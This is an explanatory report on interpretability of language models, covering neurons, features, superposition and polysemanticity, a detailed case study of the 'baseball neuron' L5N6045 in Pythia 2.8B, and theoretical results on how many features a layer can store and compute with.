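# Which interpretability techniques can be trusted when features are spread across many neurons

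## Neurons, features and two ways of testing an explanation

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A language model is a network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training sets billions of numbers inside it, called weights. Nobody chooses what each weight should do, so researchers have to work backwards from the trained network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this mechanistic interpretability and compares it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

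One popular way to explain part of a model is to label a single neuron, one of the model's small components, with a concept. A well-documented example is a neuron associated with baseball in the open model Pythia 2.8B. Researchers support such a label by showing that the neuron becomes active on text about the concept and that switching it off changes the model's answers about that concept. Both findings can be correct even if the label is wrong for most of the text the model handles, because many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things.

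### What a neuron computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A final step converts the vector into a score for every token that could come next.

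The model alternates between attention layers and MLP layers. Attention layers carry information from one token's vector to another's, so the vector for "he" can include information about the person named earlier in the sentence. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, work on each token's vector separately. An MLP layer consists of neurons, typically about four times as many as there are numbers in the residual stream.

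Each neuron has its own input weights, one for every number in the residual stream. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The simplest such function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation, and researchers say a neuron fires when its activation is high. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example with inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 gets a sum of 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. A neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a negative sum from the same inputs, so it outputs zero.

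The neuron also has a list of output weights. The layer multiplies that list by the neuron's activation and adds the product to the residual stream, so the neuron adds nothing when its activation is zero and more as its activation grows. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the input weights as a pattern detector and the output weights as a stored value that the activation scales.

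The pattern that activates a neuron and the value it writes can concern different things. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, mention the possibility of a neuron that detects Ireland and writes Dublin. A label for such a neuron could describe either what activates it or what it writes, and it is easy to confuse the two.

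Their paper also describes a complication in newer models. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, each neuron has two lists of input weights, which produce two weighted sums. One sum goes through the nonlinear function and is then multiplied by the other to give the activation. This product can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output weights from the stream. An explanation that says a neuron fires on X therefore also needs to say whether the activation is positive or negative.

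### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a passage being in French or an athlete playing baseball. It is hard to define strictly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and are not fully satisfied with any of them. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes things a model might have discovered first, such as a chemical structure that matters for protein folding but that no chemist has described. They use a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that it is slightly circular. Without a strict definition, nobody has a list of a language model's true features against which to check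 a neuron's label.

Researchers usually think of a feature that is spread across neurons as a direction. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, which is a weighted sum whose weights can be negative. Reading a direction gives one number per token, just as reading a neuron does, and a single neuron is the special case where all the weight falls on one unit. The residual stream also has directions, which are combinations of its coordinates. The classic example of a direction comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as if some direction in the space stood for gender.

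The claim that models store features this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. It could be false for some features, but most techniques for finding features inside language models assume it.

### Why neurons get special treatment

The nonlinear function is the reason to start with neurons, even though a layer has infinitely many directions and only a limited number of neurons.

Ferrando and colleagues explain that in a network built only from weighted sums, one could rotate the axes of a layer, reverse the rotation in the next layer's weights, and get exactly the same outputs. This is like rotating the grid printed over a map, which gives every town new coordinates but doesn't move the towns. Nothing favours one set of axes over another, so there is no reason to expect the individual coordinates of such a layer to mean anything by themselves.

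ReLU and similar functions remove this freedom because they act on each coordinate separately. Rotating the axes just before ReLU would change which values it sets to zero, and so change the outputs. The axes on which the function acts, which are the neurons, therefore differ from all other directions in the layer. Such a set of axes is called a privileged basis. It makes features more likely to line up with neurons, so *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) focuses its search for interpretable units on MLP neurons. But a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features will line up this way. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models*, call it a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

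A single coordinate of the residual stream is not quite as arbitrary as the 2021 argument implies. The residual stream was long the standard example of a space without a privileged basis, since layers take from it and add to it through weighted sums. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared the original axes of 12 language models with randomly rotated ones. The original axes agreed better with other models' axes, with human brain responses to the same sentences, and with linguistic properties such as grammaticality. The advantage was small but very consistent, and the original axes still fell well short of the best rotation found.

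Their paper calls every axis of a model's hidden state a neuron. In this report, the word means only a unit of an MLP layer, taken after the nonlinear function.

### Polysemantic neurons, and superposition as one explanation

A neuron is monosemantic if it fires on only one thing and polysemantic if it fires on several unrelated things. Researchers have found polysemantic neurons in quite different kinds of models.

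The standard example from vision is unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether these share some subtle visual property, but the images they generated to excite the neuron as strongly as possible showed the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element. For language, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

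Superposition is a hypothesis that would explain these observations. It holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. If a layer holds more features than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron, so some neurons must help represent several features. Overlapping features can interfere with each other, but the arrangement can still work because most features are absent from most inputs. For example, few passages contain both Korean text and an HTTP request, so those two features seldom interfere.

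Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so the terms "polysemanticity" and "superposition" shouldn't be used interchangeably, though they often are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the simplest case. If two features each align with one of two neurons, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The features remain at right angles to each other and don't outnumber the neurons, and rotating the axes back separates them perfectly.

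Bricken and colleagues found another way neurons can become polysemantic. In their example, a neuron can only be on or off, and the text contains one of four cues, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one cue, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three words. If it fires for two cues, the model always guesses between two words. Firing for two cues scores better under the usual training objective, so training favours a shared neuron even though no features overlap. Polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

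If the features only sit at an angle to the neurons, some rotation of the axes would give every feature its own axis. Under superposition with more features than neurons, no rotation can do this because there are too few axes. Describing the features then takes more directions than the layer has neurons, and sparse autoencoders try to learn such a set.

De Varda and colleagues point out that a neuron shouldn't be dismissed just because it is polysemantic, since it may respond to several things and still favour some information more than a random mixture of units would. The label "academic citations" on the neuron above would be true but incomplete, because it omits the neuron's response to Korean.

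### Two questions to ask of any unit

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to test a proposed label for a neuron. The same tests apply to any other unit, such as a direction or a feature an autoencoder has learned.

The first test is whether the unit fires systematically on the concept. Their example is a neuron labeled "years between 2000 and 2003". If the label is right, the neuron should fire on "2001" and not on "pizza". The neuron can fail the test by missing cases of the concept or by firing on things outside it, and a researcher who looks only at the text that activates the neuron most will tend to overlook both failures.

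The second question is whether the unit is causally relevant, meaning that changing its activation changes the model's output. To test this, researchers set the activation to zero while the model runs, or replace it with the value it took on another input. For example, they can run the model on "The year after 2002 is" but replace a neuron's activation with its value from the same prompt with 2000. If that neuron alone encodes the year, the answer should change from 2003 to 2001.

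Huang and colleagues describe this as the difference between information a model encodes and information it uses. A neuron can track a concept closely even when later layers don't use it for the task at hand, so showing that a neuron encodes a concept doesn't show that the model uses that information.

We can check whether a neuron fires on everything its label covers, and on nothing else, only for the inputs we test. A label like "years between 2000 and 2003" covers endlessly many phrases, including "the year before 2002", and any test can try only some of them. Showing that nothing else makes the neuron fire is even harder, because the test has to include whatever that something else might be. Someone who tested the neuron from *Towards Monosemanticity* only on academic citations and recipes would wrongly conclude that it responds only to citations. Olah and colleagues ran into the same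 limit with far better evidence. They give seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, but concede that these don't fully rule out a rare second kind of image that also activates the neurons.

The results of interventions also depend on the inputs. Switching off the citation neuron while the model completes citations can show that the neuron matters for citations, but not what else it affects. Its effect can't be worked out from its output weights alone, even though layers only add to the residual stream. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that every later layer takes the altered vector as input and responds nonlinearly, so a change in one place alters what the rest of the network adds, by amounts that depend on the text. Researchers therefore have to run the model to measure the effect, and the result is established only for the inputs they test.

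An honest report of either test therefore specifies the inputs on which the neuron fires systematically, or on which changing it alters the output. Most people want to know what happens across the full data distribution, the whole range of text the model handles. Bricken and colleagues accordingly want a description of when a unit is active to make sense on a diverse dataset, and the unit's downstream effects to be consistent with that description. Shi and colleagues go further and distinguish six strengths of claim about a feature. Decoding the feature from the activations is near the bottom. An intervention that changes behaviour through the claimed pathway is fifth, and the strongest is an account that predicts what the model will do in situations the account was not built to fit.

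When people rely on an explanation for safety, the danger is that it may be wrong for inputs they haven't tested. Part of the original motive for this research, according to the 2021 framework paper, was that developers and users keep discovering problematic behaviours in large models years after training, and that understanding the mechanism might let people anticipate such behaviours in future models. Huang and colleagues say that adopting appealing but wrong explanations would harm uses such as safety assessments, bias detection and model editing.

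A company might monitor a neuron labelled "requests for help with weapons" after checking the label on a few hundred plainly worded requests. If the neuron doesn't activate when someone asks in slang or another language, the monitor will miss the people trying to evade it. If the neuron also activates on hunting stories, staff will learn to ignore the alarm. Switching the neuron off instead may damage an unrelated ability that uses it, while the model keeps answering the requests through other neurons that carry the same feature. The label could pass all of the original tests and still have any of these problems.

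## The baseball neuron in Pythia 2.8B

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found the baseball neuron while studying how Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. *Fact Finding* aimed to take apart a real case of superposition neuron by neuron. The researchers expected factual recall to provide one because there are always more facts to learn, so training favours packing them in tightly. The model also has to combine the parts of a name. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" is enough to identify the sport, because many people with either name have nothing to do with basketball.

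### From the whole model to five layers

The prompts were one-shot, meaning that each gave one solved example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", before the sentence the model had to complete, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The example improved the model's answers, and golf was neutral because the tested athletes all played other sports.

The Google DeepMind team started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata, a public database. They kept about 1,500 who play baseball, basketball or American football and for whom the model put more than 50% probability on the right sport. The results therefore concern athletes whose sport the model gets right. A few of these may be lucky guesses, since random guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time. The 50% threshold makes lucky guesses rarer but doesn't rule them out.

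The team then replaced more and more of the model with something simpler, checking each time how often the simplified version picked the right sport out of three.

The team began at the output end. They swapped in activations from prompts about athletes in other sports and found that only a few heads, the units that make up each attention layer, had much direct influence on the answer. The most important was head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20), which mostly reads from the last token of the athlete's name. The team replaced everything after that point with three weighted sums, one per sport, using weights from the head and from the model's final step. The sport with the highest sum was the answer. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

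The same readout also worked at earlier layers, reaching about 90% accuracy by layer 6. Accuracy fell to 85% when the team deleted the text before the name and replaced the outputs of attention layers from layer 2 onwards with their averages. For athletes with two-token names, the team could also simplify the first two layers to a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. MLP layers 2 to 6 process that sum, and the readout then gives the right sport 86% of the time.

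Some of that 86% comes from the names themselves. A probe (a simple classifier trained with labels) gets about 50% from the summed vectors before any of the five layers has run, compared with about 33% for guessing. Layer 6 is also a slightly arbitrary place to stop, since accuracy climbs gradually with more layers. The reduction is still a solid result, because it narrows the search from a whole language model to five MLP layers with a known input and a known output.

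### How well the neuron separates athletes

Those five layers contain about 50,000 neurons. One of them, L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in layer 5), activated systematically more on the names of baseball players than on those of the other athletes. The Google DeepMind team found that its activation separated the two groups with a ROC AUC of 89.3%.

The AUC is the chance that the neuron activates more strongly for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport. A neuron that does no better than chance scores 50%, and one that ranks every baseball player above every other athlete scores 100%. At 89.3%, this neuron ranks roughly one pair in nine the wrong way round. The same post later gives 88.7% for the unmodified neuron without explaining the difference, which is too small to affect any conclusion.

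AUC measures ranking, so it doesn't require a cut-off above which the neuron counts as firing. But it doesn't give the number of false alarms at any particular cut-off, which also depends on how rare baseball is in the text.

The dataset tests only whether the neuron separates baseball players from basketball and football players. Baseball is the only one of these sports played with a bat, so a neuron that detects baseball would get the same score as one that detects any sport played with a bat.

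### What changes when the neuron is switched off

The neuron adds its output to the residual stream at the end of the athlete's name. Attention head L16H20 reads from there and carries the information to the end of the prompt, where it raises the score of "baseball" and lowers the score of "football". The team could therefore trace a direct path from the neuron to the answer, which is better evidence of the neuron's effect than a correlation between its activation and the output.

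To measure how much the neuron matters, the team replaced its activation and recorded the model's loss on baseball players. Loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer, averaged over prompts. It was 0.167 for the intact model, 0.284 when the team replaced the activation with its average (mean ablation), and 0.559 when they set it to zero (zero ablation).

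Raising *e* to the power of minus the loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the right answer. For "baseball", this is about 85% in the intact model. Mean ablation lowers it to about 75% and zero ablation to about 57%.

That is a large effect for one neuron out of tens of thousands, but even under the harsher ablation, Pythia does much better than a model that splits its probability evenly among the three sports. Such a model would give "baseball" 33% and have a loss of about 1.10. Much of the information that an athlete plays baseball must therefore reach the output by routes that don't depend on this neuron. How much depends partly on which ablation one trusts, since the two produce drops of different sizes.

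The same rise in average loss could come from a small increase for every baseball player or a large one for a few, perhaps those that other neurons represent poorly. The post does not break the loss down by player. It also does not report losses for basketball players, football players or ordinary text with the neuron switched off, so we don't know what else the neuron affects.

### Working out the sport or amplifying it

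A neuron can be active and influential without contributing anything new. Suppose layers 2 to 4 have already identified an athlete as a baseball player and written this along a direction in the residual stream. A neuron in layer 5 could read that direction and increase the activation along it. It would pass both tests above while only amplifying what earlier layers had computed.

The team found signs that the neuron partly strengthens a baseball signal already in the residual stream. The cosine similarity between its input and output weights was 0.456, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. This overlap is substantial, because Pythia's residual stream has 2,560 numbers per token, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a similarity of around 0.02 in size. The input weights also overlapped with the direction that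 raises "baseball" through L16H20 (0.22) and with the direction that raises it relative to the other sports (0.184).

To test whether the neuron only boosts the final baseball signal, the team removed these three directions from its input weights and measured how well the remainder separated the athletes. The AUC fell from 88.7% to 83%, so most of what the neuron responds to lies outside the directions it would depend on if boosting were its only function.

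This rules out only the simplest kind of amplifier. Earlier layers might represent "plays baseball" along a fourth direction, different from the one L16H20 reads. The neuron would then be converting an existing answer into the form L16H20 uses, and the 83% result would be the same.

The team tried a stricter test and then withdrew it. They kept only the part of each athlete's vector at right angles to the vectors of all the other athletes (about 1,500), to remove anything that baseball players share and leave only what is particular to, say, Babe Ruth. The neuron still separated the athletes with an AUC of about 60%, which at first seemed to be evidence that it looks up individual players. But each athlete's vector is noisy, so the 1,500 vectors may not fully capture a shared baseball direction, and some of it can remain after the subtraction. The team published the experiment as a warning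 that such results can easily mislead. It is still unknown whether the neuron helps to work out the sport or only relays it.

### A brief look at ordinary text

All of this evidence comes from athletes' names. The team also looked at what the neuron does on other text, but not in detail, and thought it fairly likely that the neuron does not represent baseball across the full data distribution.

In news articles, the neuron activated systematically in baseball-like contexts and somewhat for certain other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also activated on tokens with no obvious connection to baseball, such as "External" in the heading "External Links" and " goal" in "football goalkeeping".

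Neither example is conclusive. The team couldn't easily identify the article that the "External" example came from and wondered whether it was about baseball. If it was, the neuron might have been representing the page's topic at a heading, which would be unexpected but still related to baseball. As for " goal", a reader commented on the Google DeepMind post that the neuron also lowers the score of "football" in the American sense, and that goalkeeping belongs to soccer. On that view, the neuron's behavior makes sense because it marks this "football" as not the American kind.

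The suggestion is plausible but untested. It can't fully explain the neuron's behavior, because a neuron that only ruled out American football would respond equally to baseball and basketball players. If those two sports were equally common in the dataset, such a neuron could score at most 75%. But the suggestion might be a partial explanation, in which case "baseball" would be an incomplete label even for text about sport. The cricket examples raise a similar doubt, since they would fit a label such as "sports with a bat". The three-sport dataset can't settle either question. That would require collecting text that separates the candidate labels and measuring the neuron's response to it.

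### Why one neuron didn't explain the lookup

L5N6045 was an exception. The team mainly wanted to know how the five layers map a name to a sport, and they tested two explanations.

The simpler hypothesis, which they called single-step detokenization, relies on one neuron being able to check for two words at once. Let is_michael be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and define is_jordan likewise for the surname. Then ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1) equals 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. (Pythia uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, which can do much the same.) A separate neuron for every athlete would be wasteful, so the hypothesis has each neuron respond to many athletes and each athlete activate many neurons. A neuron that covers both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan will also fire by mistake for Tim Jordan. But different neurons misfire on different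 names, so the errors mostly cancel when the outputs are added, leaving the correct facts.

If this were right, the neurons would read the name and write the facts directly, with no steps in between. The Google DeepMind team derived three predictions from this hypothesis, and all three failed.

First, the five layers should work independently, so cutting the connections between them should not hurt performance. Cutting them significantly reduced performance, especially for the connections that start at layer 2. This is the weakest of the three results, because later layers might rely on layer 2 for some fixed adjustment, such as doubling the surname's vector. Cutting the connection would then hurt performance even if layer 2 computed nothing of interest.

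Second, the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person, because the model has to recognise the same name each time. The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could complete, including his sport, the state where he went to college, his shirt number and his role in *Space Jam*. They ablated the neurons in the five layers one at a time and measured how much each ablation changed the probability of each fact. The neurons that mattered for one fact mostly did not matter for the others. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympics he played in, perhaps because both answers are years.

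Third, the neurons that write directly to L16H20 should themselves do the work of combining the two names. To measure this, the team compared a neuron's activation on a full name with its activation on names that share only one half:

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name + Jordan) − E(Michael + other surname) + E(neither)

Here E is the average activation. The result is 1 for an ideal neuron that activates only when both names are present, 0 for one that adds up their separate contributions, and −1 for one that responds fully to either name alone. The team computed it before and after each neuron's nonlinear function to separate the combining done by that neuron from any done earlier. Neurons writing directly to L16H20 accounted for a median of about 23% of the total effect, and most of the combining had happened further upstream. The team warned against relying too heavily on the measure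 because it was intricate and involved many subjective choices.

The second account, hash and lookup, starts from a limit on what a single neuron can do. A neuron that takes the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector as input adds one contribution from each name before applying its nonlinear function. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan together supply the same four contributions as Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If the neuron's sum is positive for both real players, it must be positive for at least one of the swapped names. In a 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers describe the same limit for models doing arithmetic and call it the parallelogram constraint.

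A model can avoid this problem by first giving each full name a new vector that is nearly orthogonal to the vectors of all other names, including those that share a word with it. The team calls this step hashing. A neuron in a later layer can then respond to any set of athletes without also responding to swapped names. A baseball neuron in layer 5 would fit this description well.

The strong form of the hash and lookup account is false. If the early layers only scrambled names, a probe should predict the sport no better after them than before, but its accuracy rises fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a jump between layers 4 and 5 that is partly due to the baseball neuron. The early layers also respond more strongly to known names than to invented ones, which pure hashing wouldn't do. However, they do break up the simple sum of first name and surname. On a scale from 0 (the sum survives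 untouched) to 1 (it is gone), most of them scored 0.6 to 0.7, while layers with randomly shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4. The team thinks a looser version of the account may be partly right and admits that it is very hard to falsify.

After six or seven person-months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues largely gave up on explaining the mechanism. They concluded that the lookup "was not localisable to specific neurons or even a single layer". They suspect that recalling memorised facts involves few intermediate steps that can be interpreted. They also caution that many different explanations could fit their data, which covered 1,500 facts and about 50,000 neurons. Nanda later called the results fairly negative but still ranked the project among the studies of factual recall he trusts most.

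Later work supports the same conclusion. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that accounts in which individual neurons store facts predict a lower storage capacity than language models achieve. The Anthropic researchers traced the same Michael Jordan prompt through another model, using learned features instead of neurons, and still found a complicated mixture. One of the features involved responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

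Locating the lookup in a group of layers has held up much better than locating it in neurons. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used the same athletes to change which sport three larger models associate with a person. In one version, they edited only the MLP layers where a probe's accuracy rises fastest, which are the counterparts of Pythia's lookup layers. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. About 20% of the erased facts came back, compared with as much as 63% when they chose which parts to edit only by their effect on the output. The coarse explanation that these layers look up the sport was accurate enough to guide an edit that mostly lasted, in models the original study never examined.

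### Which claims the evidence supports

The name "baseball neuron" can stand for several different claims, and the support for them varies.

| Claim about L5N6045 | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| It activates more on baseball players' names than on those of basketball and football players | Supported, for about 1,500 athletes whose sport the model gets right |
| Changing its activation changes how strongly the model predicts "baseball" for baseball players | Supported, for one form of prompt |
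| It does more than boost the baseball signal that L16H20 reads | Supported, but it may still be relaying an answer that earlier layers worked out |
| The model depends on it to identify baseball players | Mostly contradicted: without it, the right answer typically keeps 57% to 75% probability |
| It responds only to baseball | Probably false, judging from a brief check |
| Switching it off affects only baseball | Untested |
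| Raising its activation would make the model answer "baseball" for other athletes | Untested |

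## What theory predicts when features share neurons

The evidence on L5N6045 fits both a neuron that detects baseball and one that carries part of the baseball feature along with parts of other features. A little algebra shows why tests on baseball prompts can't distinguish between them.

### What firing and ablation measure

Take the activations of one MLP layer on one token and write them as a vector x, with one entry per neuron. If the layer stores each feature along its own direction, then

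x = Σ a_j f_j

where f_j is the direction of feature j, scaled to length 1, and a_j is how strongly the feature is present. Under superposition there are more features than neurons, but only a few of the a_j differ from zero on any given token. The equation assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so its consequences hold only as far as that hypothesis does.

Neuron i's activation is the i-th entry of x, which is Σ a_j f_j[i]. The neuron therefore responds to every feature whose direction has a sizeable i-th entry.

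The effect of ablation depends on how later layers read the feature. The simplest readout is the dot product of x with f_j, which multiplies matching entries and adds the products. When feature j is active alone, this gives a_j, because f_j has length 1. Neuron i supplies a_j f_j[i]² of that total, so setting it to zero removes a fraction f_j[i]² of the readout. These fractions add up to 1 across all neurons.

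Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features. (For simplicity, activations here can be negative, which ReLU would not allow.)

| Feature | Entry on neuron 1 | Entry on neuron 2 | Readout lost when neuron 1 is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 0.8 | 0.6 | 64% |
| Goalkeeping | 0.6 | −0.8 | 36% |
| Page headings | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Neuron 1 fires more strongly on page headings than on baseball, and ablating it completely removes the page-heading readout. A researcher who used only baseball prompts would miss this, however many they tried. They would see the neuron rise to 0.8 whenever baseball came up, and would see ablation remove 64% of the baseball readout. Both results are correct, and together they would seem to justify the name "baseball neuron".

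Neuron i's response to feature j grows with the entry f_j[i], while the effect of ablating the neuron grows with the square of that entry. A neuron with an entry of 0.1 still rises and falls with the feature, but ablating it removes only 1% of the readout. If a feature is spread evenly over 50 neurons, ablating any one of them removes 2%. We should therefore expect to find many neurons that track a concept but appear not to matter for it when ablated one at a time.

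The 64% figure holds only when baseball is active alone. If the token is also in a page heading, x becomes (1.8, 0.6) and the baseball readout rises from 1 to 1.8, because the two directions overlap. Ablating neuron 1 now removes 1.44 of the 1.8, or 80%.

The figure is also correct only if later layers read baseball along baseball's own direction, which they may not do. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector that writes a feature from the vector that reads it. To avoid interference, a feature's reading vector only has to be nearly at right angles to the *other* features' writing vectors. In the example, a later layer could read baseball with the vector (0, 1.67), which gives 1 for baseball and 0 for page headings. Ablating neuron 1 would then remove none of the baseball readout, even though baseball makes that neuron fire at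 0.8. So even in a model this small, knowing what makes a neuron fire isn't enough to work out the effect of ablating it.

### When networks start to share

The equation doesn't explain why a network would put up with interference. Elhage and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks and invented features, so that they knew the right answer in advance. Each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze a list of feature values v into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

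v′ = ReLU(WᵀWv + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a learned list of offsets.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network stored depended on how often the features were absent. When all five were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

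Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, two features that share one dimension. The features have directions +1 and −1, so the network stores the first feature minus the second. A ReLU applied to this number recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If each feature is independently present with probability *p* and has the value 1 when present, the expected squared error is 2*p*². Storing only one feature and always guessing that the other is absent gives an expected squared error of *p*. Sharing therefore has a lower error whenever *p* is below one half, and its error is 50 times smaller when *p* is 1%.

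Recovering the features from the shared number requires the ReLU, because the best purely linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with a ReLU on the middle layer, which gives that layer proper neurons. With ten features and five neurons, every neuron was monosemantic as long as features were present on at least about half the inputs. When features were present 20% to 50% of the time, two neurons shared three features. Below about 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic. In a different task, where 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features, neurons began to share features when features were present around 10% of the time, and all the neurons were highly polysemantic at 0.1%. Between those two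 frequencies, monosemantic neurons tended to hold the most important features.

These thresholds don't transfer to language models. They already differ between the two tasks, and researchers at Redwood Research who replicated some of the experiments found that the choice of activation function changes the results considerably. The general pattern is more likely to transfer: features share neurons more as they become rarer, and the less important ones share first. Facts about particular people are very rare features, since a language model may have learned facts about someone whose name appears less than once in a million tokens.

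In the absolute-value networks, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with small weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from the primary feature, while weaker activations come from a mixture of features. This is one reason why looking only at the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead.

The feature that activates a neuron most strongly isn't necessarily the one that depends on it most. In one arrangement the networks learned, a neuron has input weights of 2 and −½ for two features, and output weights of ½ and 2. It fires four times as strongly for the first feature as for a negative value of the second with the same magnitude, but contributes equally to both outputs. A second neuron suppresses the resulting interference.

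Testing a network on a narrow set of prompts can hide superposition. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store 20 features in ten dimensions. The features came in two sets of ten, and those in a set always appeared together. The network kept the features within each set nearly at right angles and let the two sets overlap. Anyone who tested it on inputs from only one set would have found ten clean directions and almost no sign of superposition. Baseball and goalkeeping are also at right angles in the two-neuron example, so text about sport alone would not reveal their overlap with page headings. The researchers caution that clean local structure is not enough for safety claims, which have to hold on the full data distribution and beyond it.

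### How many features fit

The number of features a layer can hold depends on how later layers read them. Let *d* be the number of dimensions, *m* the number of features, and *k* the largest number active at once.

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives the lowest requirement for *d*. If the features can be recovered by searching for the smallest combination that reproduces the activations, *d* only needs to grow like *k* log(*m*/*k*). But a neuron in the next layer can't run this search, because it only computes one weighted sum and applies a fixed function.

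Garg and colleagues proved that reading features by weighted sums takes more dimensions. A width of order *k*² log *m* is enough, and nearly that much is necessary. The *k*² comes from the worst case, in which all the active features push a reading in the same direction. Keeping the total error below ε then limits the overlap between each pair of features to about ε/*k*, and halving that limit takes about four times as many dimensions. Adding an offset and a nonlinear function to the readout doesn't reduce the required width much.

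Ordinary inputs are rarely that unlucky. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers randomly chosen directions, for which most of the interference cancels out. Without other noise, every reading is then within ε of its true value, except with probability δ, if

*d* ≥ (2*k*/ε²) ln(2*m*/δ)

With a million features, 20 of them active, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 3,060 dimensions. One MLP layer of Pythia 2.8B has about 10,000 neurons, so a layer of that size has room for far more features than neurons. But directions in a trained model aren't random, so we can't use the formula to work out how many features Pythia stores.

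Because of the difference between *k* and *k*², a layer can be wide enough for typical inputs but too narrow for the worst ones. Its readouts would then work on ordinary text but fail on certain unusual combinations of features, which a test on ordinary text would probably not include.

### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, which takes more neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute ANDs of pairs of features, such as "first name is Michael AND surname is Jordan". A layer can store a number of sparse features that grows exponentially with its width *w*, but a fixed-depth design that works for any chosen list of ANDs can compute only about *w*²/log *w* of them. This is because the weights have to encode which pairs to combine, and a layer has only about *w*² weights.

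Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed how neurons could share this work. Each neuron receives input from a random subset of the features, with an offset of −1, so it fires when at least two of them are present. This is the same sum that detects Michael Jordan in the single-step hypothesis, except that each neuron now responds to many pairs. To read one AND, a later layer averages all the neurons connected to both features, so removing one neuron hardly changes any answer. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) notes that the two constructions control errors differently over many layers. Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers, while Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after each stage.

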